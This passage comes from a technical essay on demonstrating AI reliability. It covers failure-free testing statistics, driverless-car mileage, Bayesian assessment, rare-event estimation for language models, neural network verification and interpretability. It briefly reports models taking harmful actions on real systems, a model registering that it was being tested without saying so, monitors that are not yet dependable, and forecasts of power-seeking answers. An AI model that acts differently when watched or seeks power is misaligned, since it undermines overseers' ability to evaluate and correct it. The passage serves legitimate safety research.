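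A repair can also introduce a new fault, which the curve will not show until the next failure. Littlewood's conservative answer is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the tests since the last change. This rule is especially demanding for neural networks because further training can change every parameter, whereas a programmer can repair one line of code and leave the rest alone.

Littlewood's conclusion is about how much reliability anyone can demonstrate in advance, but engineers may still build extremely reliable software. He points to civil aircraft whose safety records matched what engineers had claimed before the aircraft entered service. However, equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket.

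### Fast tests and parallel copies

Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. The number of tests needed depends on how many inputs the system receives during a mission. If each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting the aircraft requirement takes 1.14 million years of testing for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for one that receives a single input a day. They set this exception aside because flight controls cannot run that slowly.

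Many neural networks fit the exception much better. They are easy to copy, and testers don't have to wait for inputs to arrive in real time. Three billion tests at a tenth of a second each would take about nine and a half years on one machine, but only three and a half days on 1,000 machines. Computing time is no longer the main obstacle for these models.

It is harder to find three billion independent inputs that match the operational profile and to decide whether each output is right. If a person needs ten seconds per output, the checking alone would take more than 4,000 working years. A program can check the outputs when right answers are easy to recognize, but those are often the uses in which nobody has to rely on the model. Automatic checkers also make mistakes. A checker that misses half of all failures at random doubles the number of tests needed. If it always misses a certain kind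 of failure, more tests will not provide any evidence about that kind.

### Driverless cars

For driverless cars, the relevant inputs are roads, weather and other drivers, which are difficult to reproduce on a computer. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated how many miles of real driving it would take to show that such cars are safe. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, describe the calculation. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. By the formula for tests without failures, a fleet would have to drive

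$$\frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers in this respect. Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would take about 5 billion miles to show that the cars are 20% safer.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) report in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that Waymo, formerly Google's driverless car project, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020. That was about 7% of the 275 million miles. Waymo had also driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation, but those miles are evidence only to the extent that the simulation is realistic.

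Testing for more common events takes fewer miles. If accidents with injuries are 100 times as common as fatal ones, the same calculation requires 2.75 million miles without an injury. A company can therefore show that its cars rarely injure people long before it can show that they rarely kill anyone. The injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, though, because fatal accidents may have different causes.

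California also requires companies to report disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the car. These are frequent enough for growth models to be useful. Zhao and Robu's team applied eight such models to 51 months of Waymo's reports and estimated that the car would typically go 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement. They recommend these models for planning tests but not for judging safety, because the latest software update may have broken the trend. If regulators treated disengagements as a measure of safety, companies would also have an incentive to reduce disengagements rather than accidents.

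Test data may not even show whether a system is becoming more reliable. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) reanalyzed 479 disengagements reported by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's disengagements per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But the monthly counts varied more than they would if disengagements were independent, and after allowing for this, the researchers could not distinguish the trend from no change. Cruise and Pony AI still showed an improvement.

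### Evidence from before the test

RAND's calculation leaves out what engineers knew about the car before it went on the road. A Bayesian calculation can include this knowledge, but when a test has few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this problem by requiring only part of a prior from the assessor. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that a car has at most a hundredth of the human rate of fatal accidents. The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with this belief gives the least support to the claim of reliability.

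Let $p$ be the human rate, $q$ the stricter target and $\theta$ the assessor's initial confidence that the car meets the target. If the test has no fatal accidents, the worst case puts all of $\theta$ exactly at $q$ and the rest just above $p$. Such a car is bad enough to make the claim false, but good enough to be hard to detect. After $n$ miles without a fatal accident, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is

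$$\frac{\theta(1-q)^n}{\theta(1-q)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

An assessor who is initially 90% confident in the car puts the odds in its favor at 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence means raising those odds to 19 to 1, a factor of only about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles of testing. An assessor who is initially 10% confident starts at 1 to 9 and has to raise the odds by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles, more than RAND's 275 million.

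The reduction in testing in the first case is justified only if the 90% is, since the assessor had most of the final confidence before the car drove a mile. (RAND's 95% means that a car worse than claimed would pass the test at most 5% of the time, whereas the Bayesian 95% is the assessor's probability that the claim is true.) Zhao and Robu's team suggest that the initial confidence could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. They say nobody has yet found a way to justify strong enough initial confidence for the safety levels people want from driverless cars.

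If the assessor can say only how likely the car is to meet the target, the method also cannot support a claim stricter than the target, however far the car drives without a fatal accident. A single fatal accident greatly increases the mileage needed. An assessor with 90% initial confidence needs about 186 million miles without a fatal accident to support a rate of 4.12 per billion miles, but 3.9 billion if there has been one.

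### New software and new cities

Companies usually update their software and expand to new places while they collect evidence. Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculate how much of the old evidence remains useful after such changes. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatal accident, just enough for an assessor with 90% initial confidence to conclude that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the company then releases a new version or moves to a new city, the number of further miles the assessor needs to reach the same conclusion depends on how confident they are that the change has not made the car less safe.

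| Confidence that the car is no less safe after the change | Further miles needed without a fatal accident |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

Oddly, the last figure is more than twice what the original car needed when it had no record. The original assessment started from 90% confidence that the car met a strict target, whereas the assessor has only 80% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. In the worst case, the old version was almost perfect and the new one is slightly more dangerous than a human driver. The old version's record is no evidence against this possibility. Beyond a certain point, a longer perfect record makes it more likely, so the number of miles the new version must drive starts to rise.

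The same problem affects other AI systems. Pan and colleagues say that changing a system's model, instructions, tools or workflow may invalidate earlier evidence about it, and that engineers must retest whatever the change affects. A developer who updates a model every month has only a month to test each version, unless there is good reason to believe that the new version is no worse.

### Doubts about independent tests

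The calculations so far assume that tests are independent, but failures often cluster. An aircraft in a storm, for example, may meet one difficult situation after another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with two unknowns, the probability that a test fails and the probability that a failure follows another failure. In the extreme case, a system either passes every test or fails every test. A system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

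A small doubt about independence can eventually outweigh a long record of success. Consider an example based on one in Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. An assessor is 75% confident that a protection system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands and wants to claim that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000. Suppose the assessor also thinks there is a 5% chance that test results cluster. In the worst case, this is true only of a system that is too unreliable, and its tests all pass or all fail together. The assessor's confidence then changes as follows:

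| Tests without a failure | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 35,000 | about 90% |
| 300,000 | about 43% |

A long enough run of tests without a failure lowers confidence, because even a good system should have failed by then. If a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each test, we would expect about three failures in 300,000 independent tests. A perfect record over that many tests begins to suggest that the tests were too easy or that the testers overlooked failures.

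The result is different if the system might have no faults at all. With 70% initial confidence that it is perfect and the same 5% doubt about the tests, confidence levels off at about 93%, because a perfect system and a faulty one whose tests cannot reveal its faults would both pass every test. But few people would believe that a large neural network is perfect. For systems that are not assumed to be possibly perfect, Salako and Zhao find that an assessor can sometimes be more confident after a few failures than after none, because isolated failures are evidence that the tests do not all pass or fail together.

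This is a practical concern for language models, because if another model writes thousands of test questions from one template, the results may be far from independent.

### Operational profiles and local robustness

An ordinary test shows only whether a model handles one input correctly. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, also test similar inputs. This is useful for neural networks because slightly changing an input that a network handles correctly can produce an adversarial example, which it gets wrong.

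They divide the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell $i$, they estimate the probability $O_i$ that an input in actual use falls in that cell and the probability $\lambda_i$ that the network misclassifies it. The overall probability of error is

$$\lambda = \sum_i O_i\lambda_i.$$

The spam filter's overall error rate of 3% was this kind of average, taken over English and Portuguese mail. Estimating each term separately also shows engineers which inputs cause most of the errors.

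The formula is exact, but estimating its terms requires strong assumptions. The available data must represent the operational profile, and each cell must be small enough that all its inputs have the same right answer. Many cells contain no labeled examples. For these, Dong and colleagues take the network's most common answer as the right one, so if the network is wrong throughout a cell, the method counts it as right.

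The results suggest that the method can underestimate error rates. On three artificial problems, it estimated error rates of 0.49%, 0.83% and 0.52%, but the networks' error rates on ordinary test data were 1.80%, 8.00% and 0.79%. If the test data represented actual use, the ordinary test gave unbiased estimates of the same quantity. The stated upper limit for the first problem, 0.4899%, also looks too low, because Dong and colleagues' formula and reported variance give about 0.88%.

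Photographs have far too many possible cells to examine them all, so Dong and colleagues compress the images into a smaller set of features, estimate the operational profile from those, and test a sample of cells. The method needs seven assumptions. It reveals more than a plain test about where a network fails, but its estimate of the overall error rate is harder to trust.

### Estimating rare failures of language models

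Tests of language models typically contain hundreds or thousands of questions, while models in use answer billions a day. The expected number of failures is the number of questions times the probability of failure, so a one-in-a-million probability means about 1,000 failures per billion questions. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this calculation but notes that the result depends on what counts as a failure. The narrowest of its three definitions counts only harmful answers, the second adds other answers in which the model did not refuse, and the third also adds gibberish.

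In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) point out that events too rare to see in testing will still happen in such heavy use. They propose adapting methods that physicists and chemists use to estimate the probabilities of rare events. These methods can need far fewer tests than the formula for tests without failures requires, because they use more information than whether each test passed. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so researchers can measure how likely a bad answer was even when the model gave a good one.

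In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to predict failures that have not yet appeared. They measure how likely each test question is to produce a particular bad output, then extrapolate from the ten questions most likely to produce it. For example, suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the bad output, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in questions, the worst of 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the worst of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance.

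Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The predicted probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some predictions were much further off. The method did much better at predicting how often a model would choose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, such as answers that increased its own power. The average error on these was only about 15%, though people rarely use models in this way.

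The method assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the questions in use. This assumption could easily fail if attackers change their questions in response to the model's answers. Like reliability growth models, it also assumes that the trend continues. Jones and colleagues have checked this for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as in the test, but not for the billions that a widely used model receives.

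Another approach breaks a very rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a billion, for example, might consist of nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the previous steps. Researchers can estimate each step's probability from a few hundred samples, then use the samples that reach that step to generate new ones for the next. The final estimate is the product of the nine probabilities.

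*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to partly written answers. The method uses the model's internal activity to identify the partial answers that seem most likely to lead to the failure, and repeatedly shifts computing time toward them. On safety-related tasks, it was more efficient and reliable than sampling complete answers at random.

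*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies the step-by-step method directly to a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. The paper estimates how often a model would produce a particular token on random inputs, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the paper's method beat the best earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate, which may be the safer error for someone trying to rule out a catastrophe.

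These models are tiny by current standards, and the new method samples from an approximation of their activations. If the approximation is wrong about rare activations, the estimate will be wrong too.

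## The view that reliability must be shown from inside the model

Methods for estimating rare failures already use the probabilities and activations behind a model's outputs, as well as the outputs themselves. Some researchers think any strong claim about reliability needs this kind of evidence, because networks with the same test score can fail on different inputs.

Grote and colleagues discuss a standard example, a network that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies and used snow in the background as a sign of a wolf. If the wolves in the test set also stood in snow, the network would score well, but anyone who knew that it relied on snow would expect it to fail on a husky photographed in snow.

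Researchers look for evidence of reliability inside a model in two ways. Some treat the network as a mathematical function and try to prove statements about its outputs. Others try to understand how the network produces those outputs.

### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that takes in a network, a region of possible inputs and a property that the output should have. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the claim to be proved as

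$$\forall x \in X, \quad \psi(f(x)),$$

where $f$ is the network, $X$ the region and $\psi$ the property. In words, every input in the region gives an output with the property. The verifier returns either a proof of this claim or a counterexample, an input in the region whose output lacks the property. If it finds neither in the time allowed, it gives no answer.

Researchers most often study the property of local robustness. For a photograph of a stop sign, the region might contain every image in which no color value differs from the original by more than 1/255 of its range, and the property might be that the label is still "stop sign". A proof of this property shows that the region contains no adversarial examples. Within that small region, we can therefore infer from one correct label that the labels of nearby images are also correct, much as we infer from one correct thermometer reading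 that nearby readings are correct.

A tiny network is enough to show how the proofs work and why they can fail. It has two inputs, two units and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad y = h_2 - h_1.$$

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. Suppose $x_1$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, $x_2$ is between 0.1 and 0.3, and we want to prove that $y$ is always greater than 0.1. The cheapest method, interval arithmetic, works out the smallest and largest possible value at each step:

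1. $x_1 - x_2$ is between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so $h_1$ is between 0.1 and 0.5.
2. $x_1 + x_2$ is between 0.5 and 0.9, so $h_2$ is too.
3. $y$ is therefore between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

This range includes numbers below 0.1, so the method cannot prove the claim, even though the claim is true. Neither unit receives a negative number here, so ReLU changes nothing, and $y = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$, which gives a true range of 0.2 to 0.6. Interval arithmetic got its lower limit by combining the smallest $h_2$, which requires $x_1$ to be 0.4, with the largest $h_1$, which requires $x_1$ to be 0.6.

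Interval arithmetic never proves a false claim, because the range it computes always contains the true range. Verification researchers call such a method sound. Interval arithmetic is also incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove a true claim. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, says that approximations of this general kind can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

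The errors grow quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin compared a tighter method with a version that used interval arithmetic in parts of the network. The computed limits differed by up to about 6 for a four-layer network and by nearly 800 for a six-layer one.

The tighter method keeps a formula for each unit in terms of the original inputs, instead of only a range. In our example, $x_1$ cancels out in these formulas, so the method finds the exact range. It becomes approximate when a unit's input could be either positive or negative, because the verifier then encloses ReLU between two straight lines. If the input can range from −1 to 1, the upper line allows an output of 0.5 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0.

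Verifiers can also split the region and treat each part separately. If we cut the range of $x_1$ in half, interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of 0.1 for each half, which is just too low to prove that $y$ is greater than 0.1. If we cut it into quarters, the lower limit rises to 0.15 and the proof succeeds. Verifiers that keep splitting until they have an answer are called complete, but they may take too long to be practical.

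### Why exact answers become expensive

Complete verifiers often divide the problem by the states of the units instead of by the inputs. Each ReLU unit is either "on", passing its input along, or "off", giving zero. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But 20 undecided units have about a million on-off patterns, and 300 have about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

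A good verifier rules out large groups of patterns at once, so it usually needs to examine only a tiny fraction of them, but this is not guaranteed. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

A large number of parameters does not by itself make output limits impractical to compute. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed them for a network with about a billion parameters on a single graphics processor, using about 27 gigabytes of memory, though the network had only one hidden layer. Adding layers loosens the limits, which leaves more units undecided and requires more splitting.

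### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

Much of the early work was on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units, about 13,000 parameters and five inputs that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. Engineers specified ten properties for these networks. One is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

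Proof has the greatest advantage over testing for claims of this kind. If the proof is correct, the network never makes that error within the region, whatever the operational profile, so nobody has to run a billion tests or estimate how often aircraft meet head-on. However, the proof covers only the network and doesn't rule out a faulty sensor reporting the wrong position.

According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the original proofs for ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. The networks and properties have also become more complex, a trend that *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) had already observed in the competitions from 2020 to 2022. These are some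 of the 2026 tasks:

| Network's task | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice meets stated conditions in stated situations |
| Keeping a controlled system safe | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold for every state within fixed limits |
| Planning power flow in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Violations of physical limits stay within a tolerance |
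| Classifying photographs with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label stays the same when color values change slightly |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | Label stays the same when one or more pixels change |

The best verifier settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This is impressive progress, but the 94% is not an estimate of how often a verifier would succeed on a network of our choice, because people select the problems to be neither trivial nor hopeless. The largest network in the competition is also about 20,000 times smaller than the language model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

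Training a network to be easier to verify usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained in this way on the CIFAR-10 photographs. It labels 83.5% of the test photographs correctly, whereas ordinary networks can exceed 90%. For 66.0% of the photographs, a verifier could prove that the label stays correct if each color value changes by up to 2/255 of its range. A similar network labels 57.2% of the photographs correctly, and for only 35.5% of the photographs could the verifier prove that the label stays correct under changes of up to 8/255.

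These percentages combine proof with ordinary testing. Each proof covers one photograph and its close neighbors, so it guarantees nothing about the next photograph a user takes. We can expect about 66% of new photographs to have such a proof only if we assume that they come from the same source as the test set. Proofs of local robustness therefore still depend on the independent sampling assumption, unlike proofs about a whole region, such as those for ACAS Xu.

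The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and another tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late programming error. Rounding can also cause errors. Many verifiers analyze the network as if it used exact numbers, but a computer running the network rounds them, so an output very close to a limit can fall on either side of it.

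The organizers include problems with known answers to catch such mistakes. In the long run, they want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. We would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

### The specification problem

A verifier can check a property only if it is stated mathematically. Engineers could do this for ACAS Xu because "straight ahead" and "clear of conflict" correspond to ranges of numbers. But when someone asks a language model whether to accept a job offer, many different answers would be good, depending on the person and the job, and nobody can write a formula that separates them from the bad ones.

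Simpler tasks have this problem too. If we had a formula for exactly which emails are spam, it would be a perfect spam filter, and we would have no reason to train a network. People use machine learning largely for tasks they cannot specify. There are exceptions, such as writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, but they don't include open questions.

Researchers usually respond by proving a property weaker than correctness. Local robustness is popular partly because it requires only one labeled example and a rule about which changes to that example should not affect the output. But it is far from sufficient for correctness, since a filter that labels every email "not spam" is perfectly robust and misses all spam.

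Even this weaker property is difficult to state for language. Changing each pixel slightly leaves a photograph looking the same, but there is no equally simple rule for changing a sentence without changing its meaning. One benchmark in the competition, safeNLP, tests a small network that recognizes when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human, a question European law requires chatbots to answer honestly. The benchmark's designers generated paraphrases of each question, used a language model to convert them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The verifier must prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

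The box in such a proof does not exactly match the question's meaning. It may exclude some paraphrases that nobody generated, and parts of it may correspond to no sentence. The proof also takes as given the output of the language model that converts sentences into numbers, and that model is much larger than the network with the proof. Another benchmark, which tests whether a network can read handwritten digits after a realistic distortion, has a similar limitation because a second network defines which distortions are realistic.

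Researchers are extending verification to more useful properties of language. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), for example, addresses synonym substitutions that change a model's output, including in the detection of toxic text. A proof that no listed synonym changes a filter's decision would be valuable, since spammers do change their wording, but it would not show that the decision was right.

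Verification is still useful despite the specification problem. Engineers often know a few things that a system must never do, even if they cannot define everything it should do. Proof can rule out those particular errors more convincingly than any test, but without a full specification it cannot show that the system is reliable overall.

### What understanding would add

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out how a trained network computes its outputs. Researchers look for features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognizable) and circuits (groups of components that work together on a task). They test their ideas by experiment; if they think a component detects snow, for example, they can switch it off and see whether the network stops labeling huskies as wolves. Grote and colleagues compare this work to neuroscience, and it also resembles Duede's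 suggestion that scientists study networks by observation and experiment.

A successful explanation would add information that a test score lacks. It could show which features a network relies on, and so which changes in the conditions of use are likely to cause errors. It might also reveal a rare failure that no test case triggered. Scorzato asks people to understand a model's assumptions rather than every step of its mechanism, and an explanation could help with this by showing which of the network's details matter.

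The language model GPT-2 small can continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as a competent reader would. Researchers traced this ability to a circuit of attention heads, components that determine how much each word draws on the others. They classified two heads in the first layer as duplicate-token heads, which connect the second "John" to the first.

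The explanation, like most of its kind, came from observing the model on particular inputs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, used verification methods to check whether the heads would do the same on all nearby inputs. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, one head gave the most attention to the expected word every time, and the other did so 36 times. They then allowed each number representing the words to change by up to 0.0005. They could still prove for all 60 sentences that the first head's main target would not change, but could prove this for the second head in only one sentence.

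This is a useful difference between two heads that had received the same description. But the neighborhoods are so small that the proofs do not cover any other actual sentence. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest one-word substitution. At a permitted change of 0.002, the method could not prove that either head was stable. Stable attention also does not guarantee a correct output, because many other components affect the output.

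The guarantees are weaker for later layers. Zhang and colleagues have a full mathematical argument for the first layer, but for later layers they estimate part of the error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none, but this does not prove the estimate is always large enough. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. A direct search found no failures in 90.9% of cases, so many of the uncertified cases may be stable.

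### Proofs of accuracy from explanations

In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers to find the largest number in a short list, and used explanations of how the transformers worked to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. In the main version, each list has four numbers from a set of 64, so there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. A computer can run the model on all of them and count the errors, which proves the exact accuracy. But the number of possible lists grows exponentially with their length, so this method soon becomes impractical.

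An explanation can make the proof shorter. In these transformers, one attention head gives more attention to larger numbers, and another part of the computation copies the number that receives the most attention. Someone who knows this does not have to run the model on every list. It may be enough to show that the head always gives much more attention to larger numbers, that copying works for each of the 64 numbers, and that the rest of the network has too small an effect to change the result.

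The team tried 102 proof strategies on transformers trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that were more faithful to the model gave better guarantees. This gives a way to measure an explanation's quality, because if the explanation leaves out something important, either the proof fails or the guaranteed accuracy is low.

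The main difficulty was accounting for what the explanation did not cover. Trained networks contain many small irregularities that seem to have no purpose. These may mostly cancel out in practice, but a short proof has to allow for the possibility that they all favor the wrong answer at once. Interval arithmetic had the same problem in our example, when it combined values that could not occur together. In a network with many layers, these worst-case allowances add up until the guarantee is useless.

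Later projects extended the approach to other small networks. Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks that learned to combine the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Checking all 14,400 pairs is easy, but a proof based on their explanation ran three times as fast and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not get any useful guarantee from earlier explanations of the same kind of network, which suggests that those explanations had missed something. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied networks that add numbers "around a clock", as when 9 plus 5 makes 2. They found that one layer approximates the area under a curve, and aimed to use this to bound the layer's output without running every input.

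These tasks all have exact answers and a finite list of inputs, so researchers already had a complete specification. For a language model that answers open questions, they would need a far larger explanation and a definition of correctness that nobody has. The work is better evidence that explanations can support guarantees in principle than that anyone will soon have such guarantees for large models.

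### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to aim for a full explanation of how neural networks work. This proved difficult, and in December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted toward work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

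Lindsey also gives positive reasons for the change. Developers often check a model by reading its outputs and the reasoning it writes before answering, but this may become less informative as models improve. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Models have also taken harmful actions on real computer systems, and investigators want to know what internal activity led to them.

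Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved easier than explaining it completely. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, which uses two modified copies of the model. One copy turns a set of activations into a plain-language description, and the other tries to recover the activations from that description. Training rewards the pair when the recovered activations match the originals, so a description that leaves out a lot of information does badly.

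Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model had registered that it was being tested without mentioning this in its output. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test score is a poor guide to its behavior in use, and a larger test of the same kind would not fix the problem.

Tools that translate activations into text now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs while people use its models. The team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Monitoring is a much more modest role than proving a model reliable. A monitor can catch some failures as they happen, but developers have to test it to find out how many it misses, and those tests have the usual limits.

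### Whether explanations are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the network does. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, point out that many popular explanation methods change the input, watch how the output changes, and fit a simpler model to the results, without examining the network's internal computations. The simpler model may look convincing but work quite differently from the network. Grote and colleagues add that leading methods can disagree with one another and attackers can manipulate them.

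An unfaithful explanation is hard to detect because there is usually no known correct one to compare it with. The need for simplicity makes this worse. The full list of parameters describes a network perfectly faithfully, but nobody can understand it, and any description short enough to understand leaves something out. Schuster and Boge discuss a proposal to balance simplicity against faithfulness by minimizing a weighted sum of the explanation's size and its disagreement with the network.

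What an explanation can safely omit depends on its purpose. An account that matches a network's behavior 99% of the time may be good enough for debugging. It is not good enough to support a claim about failures that occur once in a million cases, because the 1% of cases it misses is 10,000 times the failure rate and may include all the failures.

Schuster and Boge propose two requirements for trusting an explanation. Each method should give consistent results across relevantly similar cases, and different methods should then agree with one another. The first requirement is necessary because several bad methods might agree on the same wrong explanation. Meeting both requirements is still not conclusive, since consistent methods can share a flaw, as the networks in an ensemble can.

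This objection is weaker against mechanistic methods because they work on the network itself. Researchers can change an internal component and check whether the output changes as expected from the explanation. They can also train a model to misbehave in a known way and test whether an investigator can find out how. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran this test with automated investigators, which did better with descriptions of the model's activations than with the comparison methods. The researchers acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward faithfulness, so a description might contain a false sentence that still helps the second copy of the model recover the activations. They therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods.

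These experiments show that people can check some explanations, but not that explanations of large models are complete. Flaws that researchers plant may also be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident.

### From the model to the world

Accurate predictions do not show that a network works the way the world does. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* argues that adding a perfectly faithful explanation of the network would not show it either. The argument uses a chain of three items:

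$$f \longleftarrow h^* \longleftarrow g^*$$

Here $f$ is the true relationship in the world, $h^*$ is the network that approximates it, and $g^*$ is an explanation of the network. We check the network's accuracy by comparing its predictions with what happens, and the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the network. We don't examine the causes at work in the world in either case. A detailed account of a circuit is more informative than a list of important features, but it still describes the network rather than the world.

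According to the paper, such an explanation can suggest how a phenomenon might work, but scientists need other evidence, such as an experiment or an established theory, to find out whether it does work that way. The paper agrees with reliabilists that people can justifiably believe a prediction without such evidence. Its objection is only to claims about mechanisms in the world.

That concession supports the view that evidence from inside the model is unnecessary. Grote and colleagues raise the possibility that internal reliability is a "red herring", and that an explanation may be at best an additional check if developers validate a model on representative data and add suitable safeguards. Krishnan's argument that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else also favors this view. The view seems right for average error rates under fixed conditions, since a few thousand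 fresh test cases give a better estimate than any explanation now available.

The case for looking inside a model is stronger when conditions may change, because we then want to know whether the features it relies on will still go along with the right answer. That depends partly on the world. An explanation might show that the wolf classifier relies on snow, but we need to know about animals to realize that a husky can stand in snow too. The objection therefore shows that explanations need outside knowledge, but it doesn't show that they are useless for predicting failures.

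Explanations are also more useful for challenging a claim of reliability than for supporting one. Researchers can challenge the wolf classifier just by confirming that snow changes its answer, but to show that it will work everywhere, they would have to know every feature that affects its answers and how each one relates to wolves and huskies. Current tools can sometimes confirm that a particular feature changes a large model's answers, but nobody has produced a complete account of this kind for a large model.

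## Whether success on test data carries over to use

The cases a model is used on usually differ somewhat from its test cases, so anyone relying on it needs to know which differences reduce its accuracy and by how much.

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, make this precise with a definition of robustness. Calling a model "robust" means little until we say what should stay stable, under which changes, over what range, and with how much loss. In symbols, a property $T$ of the model, such as its accuracy, is robust to changes in $M$ if

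$$d\left(T,\; T_{do(M=m)}\right) \leq \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \in D.$$

Here $T_{do(M=m)}$ is the value the property would have if someone set $M$ to $m$. $D$ is the range of changes we care about, $d$ measures the difference, and $\alpha$ is the largest difference we will accept.

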